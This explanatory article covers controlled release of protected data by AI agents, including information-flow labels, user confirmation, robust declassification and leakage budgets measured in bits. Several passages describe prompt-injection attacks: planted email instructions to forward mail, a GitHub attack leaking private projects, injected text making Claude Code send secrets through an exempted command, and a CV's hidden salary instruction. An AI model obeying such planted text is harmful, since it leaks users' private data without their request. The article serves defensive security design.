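# Declassification in AI Agents: User Confirmation and Leakage Budgets for Sensitive Data

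## Why agents need a controlled way to release protected data

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as an email account or a web browser, that carries out tasks for a user. It usually needs private data to do this, and many tasks require it to share some of that data. Information-flow control is a computer security method that labels each piece of data, tracks the labels as the data moves through a system, and blocks flows that the labels forbid. Declassification is a deliberate exception that permits the release of protected data to a recipient the label would otherwise exclude.

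Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an engineering post about adding labels to agents, contains a small example. Alex asks an agent to deal with the unanswered emails in an inbox. One is from Priya and previews the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but has no authority to see them yet. The label on each email is the set of people who may read it: {Alex, Priya} for the first and {Alex, Marco} for the second. Whatever the agent writes after reading both emails may draw on both, so only people who could read both originals may read the result:

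{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

A summary of the two emails may therefore go only to Alex. If the agent tries to send it to Marco, the policy engine (the program that checks each tool call against the labels) must stop the message or ask a person. If Priya had copied Marco, the intersection would have been {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could have replied without asking anyone.

The engine compares labels without examining the wording. A reply that only proposes a time to meet has the same label, {Alex}, as a reply that quotes the sales total, because the agent read both emails before writing either reply. Alex may well want the first reply to go out, but that requires an exception, and someone or something has to decide when to grant it.

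### Labels, recipients and injected text

The labels in this example specify who may receive the data (confidentiality). Labels can also specify how far to trust the data's origin (integrity). For example, a company database might count as trusted and a public web page as untrusted. A recipient is anyone or anything that data can reach, such as Marco, a website, a log file or the company that hosts a cloud model. Papers often call a recipient a "sink".

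Labels matter partly because the model may not reliably judge what to disclose. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, treats the model as an untrusted component that may be faulty, hostile or influenced by an attacker's text. On this view, the checks belong outside the model, in code it cannot change.

The main reason is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions for the agent in material it reads. A language model receives its user's instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, and no known training method makes it reliably tell them apart. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to summarize project emails and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails tells the agent to forward the top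 message in the mailbox to an outside address. An agent that obeys discloses private mail without the user's request. Researchers demonstrated a similar attack on coding assistants connected to GitHub. The attacker posted a request in a public project, and an agent with access to a private project responded by publishing private material.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven real attacks on agents and classifies each as a failure of secure information flow combined with at least one other failure, such as excessive permissions. The cases were chosen as representative, so the count doesn't measure how common such failures are. In one case, the coding agent Claude Code asked for user approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but its developers had mistakenly exempted one network command, and injected text got the agent to send secrets out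 with that command.

An agent can also disclose protected data without an attacker. Microsoft's rule of thumb is that anything an agent can do at a user's request, it can also do because the model made a mistake.

### Why a useful agent cannot keep every secret

The strictest confidentiality rule is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer described in 1982. It requires that secret inputs must not change what outsiders see. For a program P without randomness, the definition compares two starting states, M₁ and M₂, whose public parts are the same and whose secrets may differ:

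if M₁ =ₗ M₂, then P(M₁) =ₗ P(M₂)

The sign =ₗ means that the public parts match, and P(M) is the program's final state. An outsider who sees only public data can then learn nothing about the secrets.

Language models can give different answers to the same input, so a definition of noninterference for agents has to compare probabilities. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) proved such a version, with the theorem checked by a proof assistant, for a small programming language in which agents can hold conversations, generate code and run it. Under this version, changing the secrets must not change the probabilities of the public results, leaving aside whether the program finishes. Noninterference is therefore mathematically achievable for agents, but it forbids much of the work people want done.

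Suppose two travellers tell their agents to book a seat on the nine o'clock flight. The two cases are identical except for the travellers' names, which are labelled secret. Each agent must give the airline its user's name, or the ticket is useless. What an outsider sees therefore depends on the secret, so both agents violate noninterference by doing what their users wanted. Agents also need data more sensitive than names. Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026) point out in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* that agents need payment details to buy things and may need a date of birth to check in to a flight.

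This difficulty predates agents. In their survey *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands observe that noninterference rejects a program that publishes the average of a set of secret salaries. It also rejects a password check, because even a failed login reveals that one guess was wrong.

### Label creep

Ordinary use of labels also causes label creep, in which restrictions accumulate until almost no data may leave the agent. When data from several sources mixes, the result takes the strictest combination of their labels, and only declassification can relax it later. After two emails, Alex's agent had only one permitted reader left. If it keeps those emails in memory, its next twenty messages will also start with the reader set {Alex}, whatever they are about.

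This problem is smaller in conventional programs, because an analyst can often trace which variables influenced which output. No one can yet do this reliably for a language model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that the safe assumption for now is that every input influenced the output. The paper suggests research on measuring each input's actual influence, for example by removing the input and observing how the agent's actions change. Such measurements might one day justify less restrictive labels.

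In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) examined how far better system design could reduce label creep without declassification. They simulated groups of agents that split up a task of, typically, 20 tool calls, some of which bring in sensitive data. An agent that receives sensitive data, even just to pass it along, stays marked as sensitive. They measured lost utility as the share of tool calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. The baseline was an ideal network for each task, with direct links between exactly those agents that had to exchange results.

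With five working agents and four sensitive calls, routing everything through a central coordinator raised the loss by about 5 percentage points over this baseline, and arranging the agents in a ring raised it by about 3 points. Direct links greatly reduced the loss because data then passed through no intermediate agent; the correlation between link density and loss was −0.96. Spreading the work over more agents also lowered the loss, but each link needs monitoring, and a fully connected network has 10 links with five agents and 190 with twenty. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents helped too. Substantial loss remained even in the ideal network, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that design alone is not enough and that systems need declassification.

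The simulation involved no language model and no real tasks. Its measure also counts calls that a sensible policy might allow, so the percentages can't be read as task failure rates. Garby and colleagues report a result from actual agents using CaMeL, a defence in which a model writes a program and an interpreter checks the data flows as the program runs. Switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved its utility on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. Label creep may not explain the whole drop, but strict enforcement clearly reduces utility enough to matter.

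### Four questions about a release

An exception that anyone could invoke for any data would make the labels pointless. Sabelfeld and Sands group the conditions a declassification policy can impose under four questions: what information is released, who releases it, where in the system, and when. The table lists examples from their survey alongside possible answers for the reply to Marco.

| Question | Example from the survey | Alex's reply to Marco |
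|---|---|---|
| What | At most four digits of a credit card number, for a shop's records | A time to meet, without any sales figures |
| Who | The owner of the data, whom the label names | Alex, or Priya if she controls the figures |
| Where | A designated declassifier, the only route from secret to public | A check in front of the email tool |
| When | A software key, after confirmation of payment | Sales figures, once the company has published them |

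A policy can define "what" may be released with mathematical precision. It divides the possible values of a secret into groups, and the recipient may learn which group contains the true value but nothing more specific. If an agent may tell a shop only whether a customer is over eighteen, all possible birth dates fall into two groups, and any two dates in the same group must lead to the same message. If all dates are in one group, the policy reduces to noninterference. Sabelfeld and Sands treat "how much" as an abstraction of "what", which allows a release to be measured in bits and counted against a budget.

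A release rule that settles one question well can still fail because it leaves another open. For example, a rule might let each purchase reveal at most four digits of a card number but not specify who chooses the digits. An attacker can then request a different four with each purchase and have all sixteen after four purchases, without breaking the rule.

### Keeping attackers out of the decision

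Zdancewic and Myers (2001), in *Robust Declassification*, introduced a condition aimed at this kind of abuse. Declassification is robust if an attacker can influence neither whether a release happens nor what it contains. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, illustrate it with a program of one line:

if x then y := declassify(z)

Here z is secret, y is public and x is a switch. An attacker who can set x controls whether the secret is released, and one who can copy another secret into z controls which secret is released. If the attacker can do neither, the release is robust, and an attacker who interferes with the program learns no more than one who only watches it. However, a robust release is not necessarily a sensible one, since a program that always publishes the entire secret is robust because no attacker influences the release.

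In an agent, the model's decision to call the email tool corresponds to x, and the text of the message corresponds to z. Both come from a model that may have read the attacker's words. Marco could add a line to his email asking for the sales figures to be attached "for reference", and if the agent complied, he would have influenced both the decision and the content. Since the model's output inherits the integrity label of everything the model has read, any release it decides on its own after reading even one untrusted email counts as attacker-influenced.

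Telling the model to be careful is not enough to protect the data. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) argues that attackers manipulate how an agent interprets the rules in its prompt, and it moves the mandatory check into code that intercepts tool calls. When that code cannot classify a recipient, the design still relies on a content checker, which is another model with its own prompt that an attacker may also be able to mislead.

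*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a model may propose a release, but trusted code must put the proposal into a standard form, validate it and issue a narrow permission tied to one destination. A time interval or a file path can qualify, but not a free-form explanation. The paper mainly addresses untrusted text gaining power over an agent's actions, but the same arrangement suits confidential data. It would allow a meeting time for Marco but not a chatty paragraph.

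A sample Microsoft policy for posting messages to a Teams channel illustrates robustness. If the agent has read only trusted material, the policy allows the message. If the agent has read anything untrusted, the policy engine compares the channel's members with the permitted readers. When some members lack permission, it asks a person whether to send the message and names the users who would newly gain access. Injected text therefore can't cause a release to those users without a person's approval. The policy protects less against the model's own errors, because it doesn't check the channel's members when the agent has read only trusted material.

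Myers and colleagues acknowledge that full robustness is too strict for many useful systems, so they add an operation called endorsement, which explicitly treats a piece of untrusted data as trusted for a purpose. A user's confirmation can serve as an endorsement. If Alex reads the draft, sees that it will go to Marco and accepts it, the decision no longer rests with a model that an attacker may have steered. The confirmation is only useful if Alex reads the draft. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests lead to confirmation fatigue, the habit of approving without reading. An attacker can also write text meant to mislead both the person and the model.

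The following sections examine two controls, asking the user and limiting total leakage. The second is needed because releases that look harmless one at a time, like the four card digits, can add up. Garby and colleagues found a case of this in CaMeL. Whether its policy blocks a given run can depend on a secret, in which case the outcome reveals one bit, and an ordinary retry loop outside the tracked part of the system lets an attacker repeat this until they have the whole secret. A user approving each step separately would have little reason to object, whereas a running total would show the leakage building up.

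## How a release is priced and charged to a budget

Leakage is how much a release improves an observer's ability to guess a secret, usually measured in bits. Keeping a running total requires measuring every release in a unit that can be added across releases. A leakage budget is a fixed limit on that total over a stated scope, such as one answer, task or document. The ledger records the charges already made against the budget.

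### The steps of a priced release

The following procedure combines a leakage budget with user confirmation. It draws on several designs, and no single system works exactly this way. "Trusted code" means code outside the model that the model cannot change.

1. The agent proposes a release, which consists of an exact message and a recipient.
2. Trusted code puts the message into a standard form, uses the labels to identify the protected data behind it, and calculates a price in bits.
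3. The code checks the balance. If the price would take the total over the budget, the code refuses, and the agent can propose a less detailed message.
4. The code shows the user the exact content and the recipient, and waits for approval.
5. The code debits the ledger.
6. The code sends the approved message without changing it.
7. The code records what it sent, to whom and when.

Suppose Alex's agent needs to propose a meeting to Marco and can only send him a message naming one of forty half-hour slots. The choice of slot can reveal at most 5.3 bits about the sales figures, as calculated below, even if an attacker has steered the model into using the slots as a code. If at least 5.3 bits remain in the budget, Alex sees the chosen time and Marco's name and decides whether to send the message.

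The balance check comes before the confirmation so that Alex doesn't have to read requests that the budget would block anyway. The debit comes before the sending in case the program crashes between the two. A crash after the debit leaves the ledger too high, which wastes some budget but discloses nothing. In the opposite order, a crash could leave Marco with a message that was never recorded in the ledger. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime for agents (the program that turns a model's requests into actions) that uses the safer order, storing its log records before any action they authorize leaves the process.

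L3M also ties a build script's approval to the text the user read. The runtime stores a hash, which is a short fingerprint of that text, and any later edit cancels the approval. A system could do the same for a one-shot release, which approves one exact message to one recipient. When an agent works on several things at once, two messages could each pass the ledger's balance check but together exceed the budget, so the code should either reserve the price at step 3 or check the balance again at step 5.

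The ledger keeps a running total of the bits released, which Alex can't do. A number of bits doesn't show whether Marco should have the information, so Alex still has to judge that.

### Min-entropy leakage

Geoffrey Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, proposed the measure that this section uses to set prices. He considers an adversary who gets one guess at a secret X. Before any release, the best strategy is to name the most likely value, and Smith calls the probability that this succeeds the vulnerability of X:

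V(X) = maxₓ P(X = x)

After the adversary sees an output y, the best guess is the most likely value given y. The average chance of success over all outputs is

V(X|Y) = Σᵧ P(Y = y) · maxₓ P(X = x | Y = y)

Min-entropy leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the release raises this chance:

leakage = log₂ ( V(X|Y) / V(X) )

A leakage of 3 bits therefore means that the release makes a correct guess 2³ = 8 times as likely, on average. Vulnerability is defined for a single guess, but it also gives a bound for several. Smith points out that an adversary with m guesses succeeds with probability at most m times the vulnerability.

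The formula simplifies when every value of the secret is equally likely and the release is deterministic, meaning that a given secret always produces the same output. Suppose the secret has n possible values and the release has k possible outputs. The outputs sort the values into k groups. An adversary who learns that the secret is in a group of size g guesses correctly with probability 1/g, and that group comes up with probability g/n. The product is 1/n for every group, so the total over all groups is k/n. The release therefore raises the adversary's chance of guessing correctly from 1/n to k/n, and the leakage is log₂ k, which depends only on the number of possible outputs.

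### The price of a date of birth

If a person could be any age up to 100 and each year has 365 days, there are 36,500 possible dates of birth, all assumed to be equally likely.

| Release | Possible outputs | Leakage | Chance of then guessing the full date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 bits | 1 in 36,500 |
| "Over 18?" | 2 | 1 bit | 1 in 18,250 on average |
| Year | 100 | 6.6 bits | 1 in 365 |
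| Day and month, without the year | 365 | 8.5 bits | 1 in 100 |
| Full date | 36,500 | 15.2 bits | Certain |

The average of 1 bit for "Over 18?" conceals a large difference between the two answers. If the answer is no, 18 years remain, or 6,570 dates. The chance of a correct guess rises by a factor of 5.6, which is 2.5 bits. If the answer is yes, 29,930 dates remain, the factor is 1.2, and the leakage is only 0.3 bits. (The 1 bit is the logarithm of the average factor, which is 2. It is not the average of 2.5 and 0.3.)

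A budget designer has to choose which of these figures to charge. The average undercharges for minors, who are often the people the question is meant to protect. Charging 2.5 bits for a no and 0.3 bits for a yes would match what each answer discloses, but then anyone who can see the balance, or notice when the budget runs out, can work out the answer. A refusal to answer can also leak information if it depends on the secret. Charging 2.5 bits for either answer avoids undercharging for minors and keeps the charge from revealing the answer, but it overcharges for adults.

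### Why an average measure can misstate the risk

When Smith wrote, most researchers measured leakage with Shannon mutual information. It starts from Shannon entropy, which is roughly the average number of bits needed to write down the secret efficiently:

H(X) = Σₓ P(X = x) · log₂ ( 1 / P(X = x) )

Mutual information is the amount by which the release lowers this average, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). The two measures agree when a deterministic release divides equally likely secrets into groups of equal size, as the year of birth does. They can disagree sharply otherwise, and Smith showed this with a pair of programs. With a random 64-bit number as the secret, they work as follows:

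- Program A prints the whole secret if it is divisible by 8 and prints the number 1 otherwise.
- Program B always prints the last 9 bits of the secret and nothing else.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon mutual information | 8.2 bits | 9 bits |
| Min-entropy leakage | about 61 bits | 9 bits |
| Chance of then guessing the secret | about 1 in 8 | 1 in 2⁵⁵ |

Measured by mutual information, program B leaks slightly more than program A. But program A reveals the entire secret one time in eight, while program B leaves 55 bits unknown. Mutual information averages the rare full disclosure with the many cases in which program A reveals almost nothing. Min-entropy leakage is instead based on the number of possible outputs. Program A has 2⁶¹ + 1 possible outputs, one for each multiple of 8 and one for everything else, so its leakage is about 61 bits.

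An agent whose model usually behaves well but occasionally pastes a whole document into a message resembles program A, so a budget measured in mutual information could deduct only a little for its messages.

Min-entropy leakage also misses some differences between programs. Smith compares program A with a program that always prints all but the last 3 bits of the secret. Both leak about 61 bits, but program A reveals either the whole secret or very little, while the second program never reveals all of it. *Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs* (2013) also warns that min-entropy can give counter-intuitive values, and *Quantitative Information Flow Under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* describes a long-standing debate over the merits of the two measures. Min-entropy is practical for a budget because it converts directly into a limit on the chance of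 a correct guess. Agent systems also use other measures. OCELOT, which sets a budget for a whole task, relies on calibrated costs, and ADLER, which limits what an answer tells a cloud model, bases its charges on Rényi and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences.

### Prices that need no probability model

The calculations so far gave every date of birth the same probability. In practice, trusted code rarely has information about what a recipient already believes. The operators of a university website may assume that a new student is between 18 and 22, and Marco may have a good idea of the sales figures before he asks.

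Leakage is at most the logarithm of the number of possible outputs, whatever the recipient believes beforehand. After a deterministic release, the recipient's chance of guessing the secret correctly is the sum, over all outputs, of the probability of the most likely secret that produces each output. None of these probabilities can exceed V(X), the probability of the most likely secret overall, so with k outputs the sum is at most k · V(X) and the leakage is at most log₂ k.

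Lecture slides from École Polytechnique define the min-capacity of a release as the largest leakage over all possible prior beliefs. If the release involves randomness, trusted code computes it by taking the highest probability that any secret gives to each output, adding these probabilities and taking the logarithm. The min-capacity is never smaller than the maximum mutual information over the same prior beliefs, so a cap on min-capacity also limits mutual information.

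The cap can be much higher than the actual leakage. If the university website already has information that correctly narrows the student's birth year to five possibilities, then learning the year reveals log₂ 5 = 2.3 bits, not 6.6. The ledger would still charge 6.6 bits, since trusted code can't safely assume what information the website already has.

To use the cap correctly, the code must count everything the recipient can observe. Marco's forty slots give log₂ 40 = 5.3 bits only if the agent has no other choices. If the agent could also choose whether to send the message now or an hour later, there would be 80 outputs and a cap of 6.3 bits. Being able to send nothing adds another output.

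The cap also limits the factor by which a recipient's chance of guessing a secret can grow, so it gives less protection to secrets that are already easy to guess. A budget of 6 bits allows that chance to grow 64-fold, which still leaves at most 1 chance in 570 of guessing a uniformly distributed date of birth. A recipient who already has a 1 in 10 chance of naming a diagnosis needs little more than 3 bits to become certain. A budget of 1 bit or more gives no protection to a yes-or-no secret, such as the result of a medical test.

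The code can sometimes rank two releases without any numbers. The year of birth is less detailed than the full date, because anyone who knows the date can work out the year. *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow* (2011) shows that the coarser release is no more revealing than the finer one, for every prior distribution and any number of guesses. An agent whose first proposal exceeds the budget can therefore reduce the risk by coarsening it. The code can't rank the year against the day and month this way, since neither can be worked out from the other.

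### Counting bytes and choices in L3M

The number of possible outputs is obvious when an agent releases a meeting slot or a year, but most agents write free text. An appendix to L3M describes a way to bound leakage for messages that can be any string of bytes, but Eisenach and colleagues have not yet implemented it.

In the design, stored data carries a label for a kind of information, such as payroll. The runtime counts bytes wherever they enter or leave an agent, including file reads, web requests and messages to other agents. For each kind K it keeps two running totals. The total ingress(K) counts the bytes of that kind that have entered the agent's state, and egress(K) counts the bytes the agent has sent while holding data of that kind. The bound is

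leak(K) ≤ min( ingress(K), egress(K) )

The ingress limit follows from the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem that processing data cannot add information about a secret. An agent that has read 64 bytes of payroll data can't reveal more than 64 bytes about payroll, however much it writes. The egress limit counts the full length of every outgoing message, since a model could hide part of a secret in any byte.

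Suppose the agent holds 64 secret bytes and sends two requests of 50 bytes each. The totals are 64 bytes in and 100 bytes out, so it has leaked at most 64 bytes. Applying the formula to each request separately would charge 50 bytes twice, for a total of 100, which is more than the agent held. The design therefore takes the minimum once, over the total bytes in and out.

Counting bytes can overstate how much information a release contains. A date of birth written as ten characters takes up 10 bytes, or 80 bits, although it carries only 15.2 bits of information. The design allows the runtime to charge for the size of any lossless encoding instead, and a day number between 1 and 36,500 fits into 16 bits. A compressor would similarly reduce the charge for standard phrases.

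The charge falls most when the agent can only choose from a list of options. In L3M's example, a parent agent holds the secrets and has no network access, while its child has network access and no secrets. The child does its research in public and returns a menu of N options, and the parent replies with the number of one option. However much private data the parent has read, this reply carries at most log₂ N bits, which is 8 bits for a menu of 256. The bound holds only if the child can understand the menu by itself. If the parent wrote any of the options using secret data, the runtime has to charge for that text as ordinary bytes.

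Eisenach and colleagues state that these bounds hold only if every route is counted. Their design charges any connection to the outside world that matches no rule as non-public data, so a missing rule leads to an overcharge.

### Why influence is not leakage

Byte counts don't measure how the model used the data. An agent may read the whole payroll file and then write an unrelated message. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer et al., 2026) estimates how strongly particular parts of the input affected the output, which is the kind of measurement that could reduce label creep.

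A language model converts each piece of text (a token) into a list of numbers called an embedding. GIF makes small random changes to the embeddings of one passage and considers how much the probabilities of the model's next token shift. Its score approximates the mutual information between the random change and the next token:

score = ½ Σᵢ log( 1 + τλᵢ )

Here τ is the size of the random changes, and each λᵢ measures how sensitive the output is to changes in one direction. In an example from the paper, a job applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000, and the hiring agent obeys. GIF attributes 82 bits of the recommendation to the hidden instruction, 27 bits to the system prompt, which contains the real hiring criteria, and 16 bits to the remaining text.

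These figures are in bits, but a ledger can't deduct them from a leakage budget, because they don't measure what a recipient learns about a secret. The attacker wrote the injected instruction, and so learned nothing private from its 82 bits of influence. The formula can also score a leak too low. If a model copies a year of birth into a form and is almost certain of each token, small changes to the embeddings barely move the probabilities, so the score is near zero even though the recipient learns up to 6.6 bits.

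The score also depends on τ, which the user of the method chooses. GIF's guarantee applies only as τ approaches zero, so it doesn't cover a change as large as replacing one date of birth with another. Štorek and colleagues don't treat the raw scores as calibrated across methods and use rankings of the input tokens in their comparisons.

GIF missed almost none of the harmful flows on three agent benchmarks. Using it to select the material for a small model to judge improved that model's F2 score, which penalizes missed flows more than false alarms, by up to 17% on average. Trusted code could therefore use GIF to help decide which releases need a closer look, while the amount charged to the leakage budget comes from a bound on the outputs.

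### Why charges add

The bits charged for successive releases add because the numbers of possible outputs multiply. A recipient who learns the year of birth and then the day and month has received one of 100 × 365 = 36,500 combinations. The logarithm turns this product into a sum of about 6.6 and 8.5 bits, which is 15.2 bits when only the total is rounded.

The sum remains valid when each question depends on the previous answers. *Some Recent Results on Min-Entropy Leakage* (Smith, 2012) presents bounds on the leakage of such adaptive sequences in terms of the leakage of their parts. For deterministic releases, the sum's validity can be shown with a tree of all possible conversations, which splits into k branches whenever an answer has k possible values. The root has a weight of 1, and each split divides the weight equally among the branches. A conversation that uses b bits of the budget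 ends with a weight of 2⁻ᵇ. If no conversation can use more than B bits, every ending weighs at least 2⁻ᴮ, so the tree has at most 2ᴮ endings. All the questions together therefore leak at most B bits, however the recipient chose them.

Adding the charges for overlapping facts about the same secret overstates the leak. For example, a recipient who knows a person's year of birth usually knows whether that person is over 18. Only people born in one year could be either over or under 18, so the two answers together have 101 possible outcomes and leak at most 6.7 bits. A ledger that adds the two charges records 7.6 bits. This error is safe, but it uses up the budget faster than necessary. Trusted code that keeps a record of earlier messages can correct the clearest cases, for example by charging nothing when the agent sends the same recipient the same fact again.

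Correlation between different secrets is more dangerous. If a ledger keeps separate budgets for the birth dates of twins, releasing one date in full charges nothing to the other twin's budget, although the recipient now knows both dates. Similarly, an appointment at a cancer clinic reveals something about a diagnosis. To prevent this, the designer has to put related secrets under one budget, which requires knowing in advance that they are related.

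The charge for each release must also be an upper bound on leakage that holds for any prior belief, or the sum of the charges can be too low. Suppose 10% of people have a condition, and an agent releases the results of two independent tests that are each right 80% of the time. After one positive result, the better guess is still that the person is healthy, so the chance of guessing correctly stays at 90% and the min-entropy leakage is zero. After two positive results, the better guess is that the person has the condition, and the overall chance of a correct guess rises to 92.8%. Adding the min-entropy leakage of each test separately would therefore give a total of zero, even though the two results together leak information. The min-capacity of each test is log₂ 1.6 ≈ 0.7 bits, and adding these two values gives a valid limit on the total leakage.

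### Filters and odometers

A ledger can stop releases or only report the total. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) precisely defines both functions for differential privacy, a method of publishing statistics that limits how much any one person's record can change the probabilities of the results. The parameter ε limits the natural logarithm of this change, so its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

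A privacy filter takes a budget at the start and, after each round, signals whether to continue or halt. Except with a small probability δ, it signals a halt before the total loss exceeds the budget. A privacy odometer needs no budget and reports an upper bound on the total loss after each round. Except with probability δ, the true loss stays within the reported bound in every round.

Earlier theorems for adding up privacy losses assumed that the analyst had fixed the number of rounds and the ε of each round in advance. An agent can't do this because it decides what to send next after seeing the replies. Rogers and colleagues proved that the losses can still be added when these choices are made along the way, for both filters and odometers. *DDUO* (2021), which applies filters and odometers to running programs, notes that this flexibility adds nothing to the total when the losses are summed.

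The flexibility causes trouble for a more economical formula. For k rounds of equal and small ε, the "advanced composition" theorem gives a total of about

ε √( 8k ln(1/δ) )

instead of kε. With 10,000 rounds at ε = 0.01 and δ of one in a million, plain addition gives 100 nats and the theorem gives 10.5. Rogers and colleagues showed that an analyst who chooses each ε along the way can't simply put the chosen values into the formula. They constructed a filter that achieves nearly the same saving, and they proved that any odometer must sometimes do slightly worse than a filter. An agent's ledger that uses plain addition avoids the issue, although it will reach its limit sooner.

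An odometer alone does not limit future leakage. Rogers and colleagues give the example of a program that keeps asking questions until a noisy answer passes a threshold. Because it may run for any length of time, nobody can state its total loss in advance. An agent that resubmits a form with more personal details until a website accepts it has the same problem. An odometer would report the leakage accurately, but a filter would be needed to stop it.

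The L3M design separates counting from enforcement. One component keeps a total that can only grow, and a separate limit can block an action based on that total. An administrator can therefore change the limit without any risk of corrupting the count.

### What the budget covers and when it resets

A filter guarantees a limit only within its scope. If a shopping agent has a budget of 7 bits per task for its user's date of birth, it can give a website the year in one task, the month in the next and the day in a third. Each task stays within its budget, but the website ends up with the full date. The credit card rule from the previous section fails for the same reason. Revealing four digits uses 13.3 bits, and a 13.3-bit budget for the life of the card, instead of for each purchase, would block the release of four new digits in a later purchase.

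A separate budget for each recipient has a similar weakness. If each budget is 9 bits, one shop can learn the year of birth and another the day and month, and the two can combine their records. Trusted code usually can't tell which recipients share data. A total across all recipients covers this case but blocks more harmless releases, because the ledger counts the same fact again for every new shop. A designer could use both, with a tight limit for each recipient and a looser one overall.

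Resets are especially risky when the agent or an attacker can trigger them. If every new task starts with a fresh budget, an attacker can multiply the budget by ten by injecting text that makes the agent split one job into ten tasks. Starting extra agents can have the same effect. The L3M design addresses this by charging every message between agents to the sender and passing the sender's labels to the receiver. It also attaches a saved file's charge to a hash of the file's contents. If someone has altered the file, the runtime charges its full size as non-public data when an agent next reads it.

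Time alone is a poor reason to reset a budget. A date of birth never changes, so a recipient who collects 2 bits every month can learn all of it in eight months. A reset is justified when the secret has changed, as when a bank issues a new random PIN, because knowing about the old PIN doesn't help the recipient guess the new one. Account balances and sales figures fall between these two cases. They change from quarter to quarter, but a recipient who knows the old figures can make a good guess at the new ones, and a full reset would ignore that.

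## Budgeted answers before AI agents: the birthday example

A budget in bits limits the factor by which a recipient's chance of guessing a secret can grow, while a knowledge-based policy limits the chance itself. For example, a user might require that no advertiser ever have a better than 20% chance of naming the user's birthday. *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge-based Security Policies* (Mardziel, Magill and colleagues, 2011) describes a monitor that enforces such policies, a program that answers outsiders' questions about a user's data and keeps a model of what each outsider believes. It refuses any question whose answer could raise the outsider's chance of guessing the secret above the limit.

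Such a policy can allow more than a rule that protects a whole record. A horoscope service needs the day and month of birth, and a music service may need only the year, so a rule that hides the full date blocks both. But combining such details can identify a person. Mardziel (2015), in *Modeling, Quantifying, and Limiting Adversary Knowledge*, cites estimates that postcode, date of birth and gender together uniquely identified 87% of Americans in the 1990 census and 63% in the 2000 census.

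### Why the monitor must refuse a harmless question

Mardziel works through the case of Bob, who was born in 1980 on day 270 of the year, with days numbered from 0 to 364. Bob sets a threshold of 20% for the day alone and 5% for the day and year together. The monitor models an advertiser who considers every day and every birth year from 1956 to 1992 equally likely.

The advertiser has a birthday offer and asks whether Bob's birthday falls in the coming week, days 260 to 266. The next day it asks the same question about days 261 to 267. Each time, the monitor works out the effect of both possible answers before it gives one.

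| Question | Days left after "yes" | Days left after "no" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 260 to 266 | 7 (14.3% chance of a correct guess) | 358 (0.28%) | Answer "no" |
| Days 261 to 267, after the first "no" | 1, day 267 (100%) | 357 (0.28%) | Refuse |

The monitor refuses the second question even though the true answer is also "no", from which the advertiser would learn almost nothing. If the monitor refused only when the true answer would break the threshold, it would refuse only for people born on day 267 and answer "no" for everyone else. An advertiser who understood this rule could then infer from a refusal that the person was born on day 267. Since the monitor refuses for all 358 remaining birthdays, the advertiser learns nothing from the refusal.

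The rule is to answer a question only if

max over possible answers y of maxₓ P(X = x | y) ≤ h

where X is the secret, the probabilities are those the advertiser would hold after hearing y, and h is the threshold. The true value of the secret doesn't appear in the formula. An advertiser with the same model of its own beliefs could therefore predict every refusal without asking, a property known as simulatability.

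The 5% threshold would not have stopped the second question, because a "yes" would have left 37 possible birth years and therefore a 2.7% chance of guessing the full date. Bob needs a separate threshold for each part of the data he wants to protect.

The monitor can answer if the advertiser waits until day 265 and then asks about days 265 to 271. The first "no" already ruled out days 265 and 266, so a "yes" would leave five days, each with a probability of exactly 20%, which is within the limit. A monitor that had to approve both questions in advance would refuse this pair, because two "yes" answers would leave only days 265 and 266. Mardziel uses a similar pair to show the advantage of tracking the answers given.

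The ledger described earlier would count each of the two original questions as 1 bit, because each has two possible answers. Together they raise the average chance of a correct guess from 1 in 365 to at most 4 in 365. That limit is correct, but for someone born on day 267 the chance becomes 100%, about 91 times the average. The threshold protects that person because the monitor checks each possible answer separately.

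This protection requires more computation than adding up bits. Mardziel's monitor stores a belief as blocks of equally likely dates, and the first "no" leaves two blocks, one on each side of the excluded week. Suppose the advertiser then asks whether Bob turns a round age, such as 30, this year, using a program that also returns "yes" at random one time in ten. A "no" produces ten blocks and a "yes" produces eighteen. To limit the number of blocks, the monitor merges some and stores upper and lower limits on their probabilities. Merging never understates the advertiser's chance of guessing correctly, but it can overstate it and make the monitor refuse a safe question.

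### Computing the bounds ahead of time

In *Anosy*, Guria, Vazou and colleagues (2022) moved the slow part of the calculation to when a program is compiled, before it handles any real data. Their system, also called Anosy, controls declassification in Haskell programs. For each yes-or-no question in a program, it looks for a set of secrets that would all produce "yes" and a set that would all produce "no". Each set is a box, meaning one range of values for each number in the secret. A solver proposes the ranges, and a separate proof checker confirms that every secret in the box gives the stated answer.

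When the program runs, Anosy counts the secrets in each box that the recipient still considers possible. It permits the release only if both counts satisfy the policy, for example by exceeding 100. Because each box lies inside the true set, its count can be too low but never too high. An inaccurate box can therefore cause an unnecessary refusal but not a leak.

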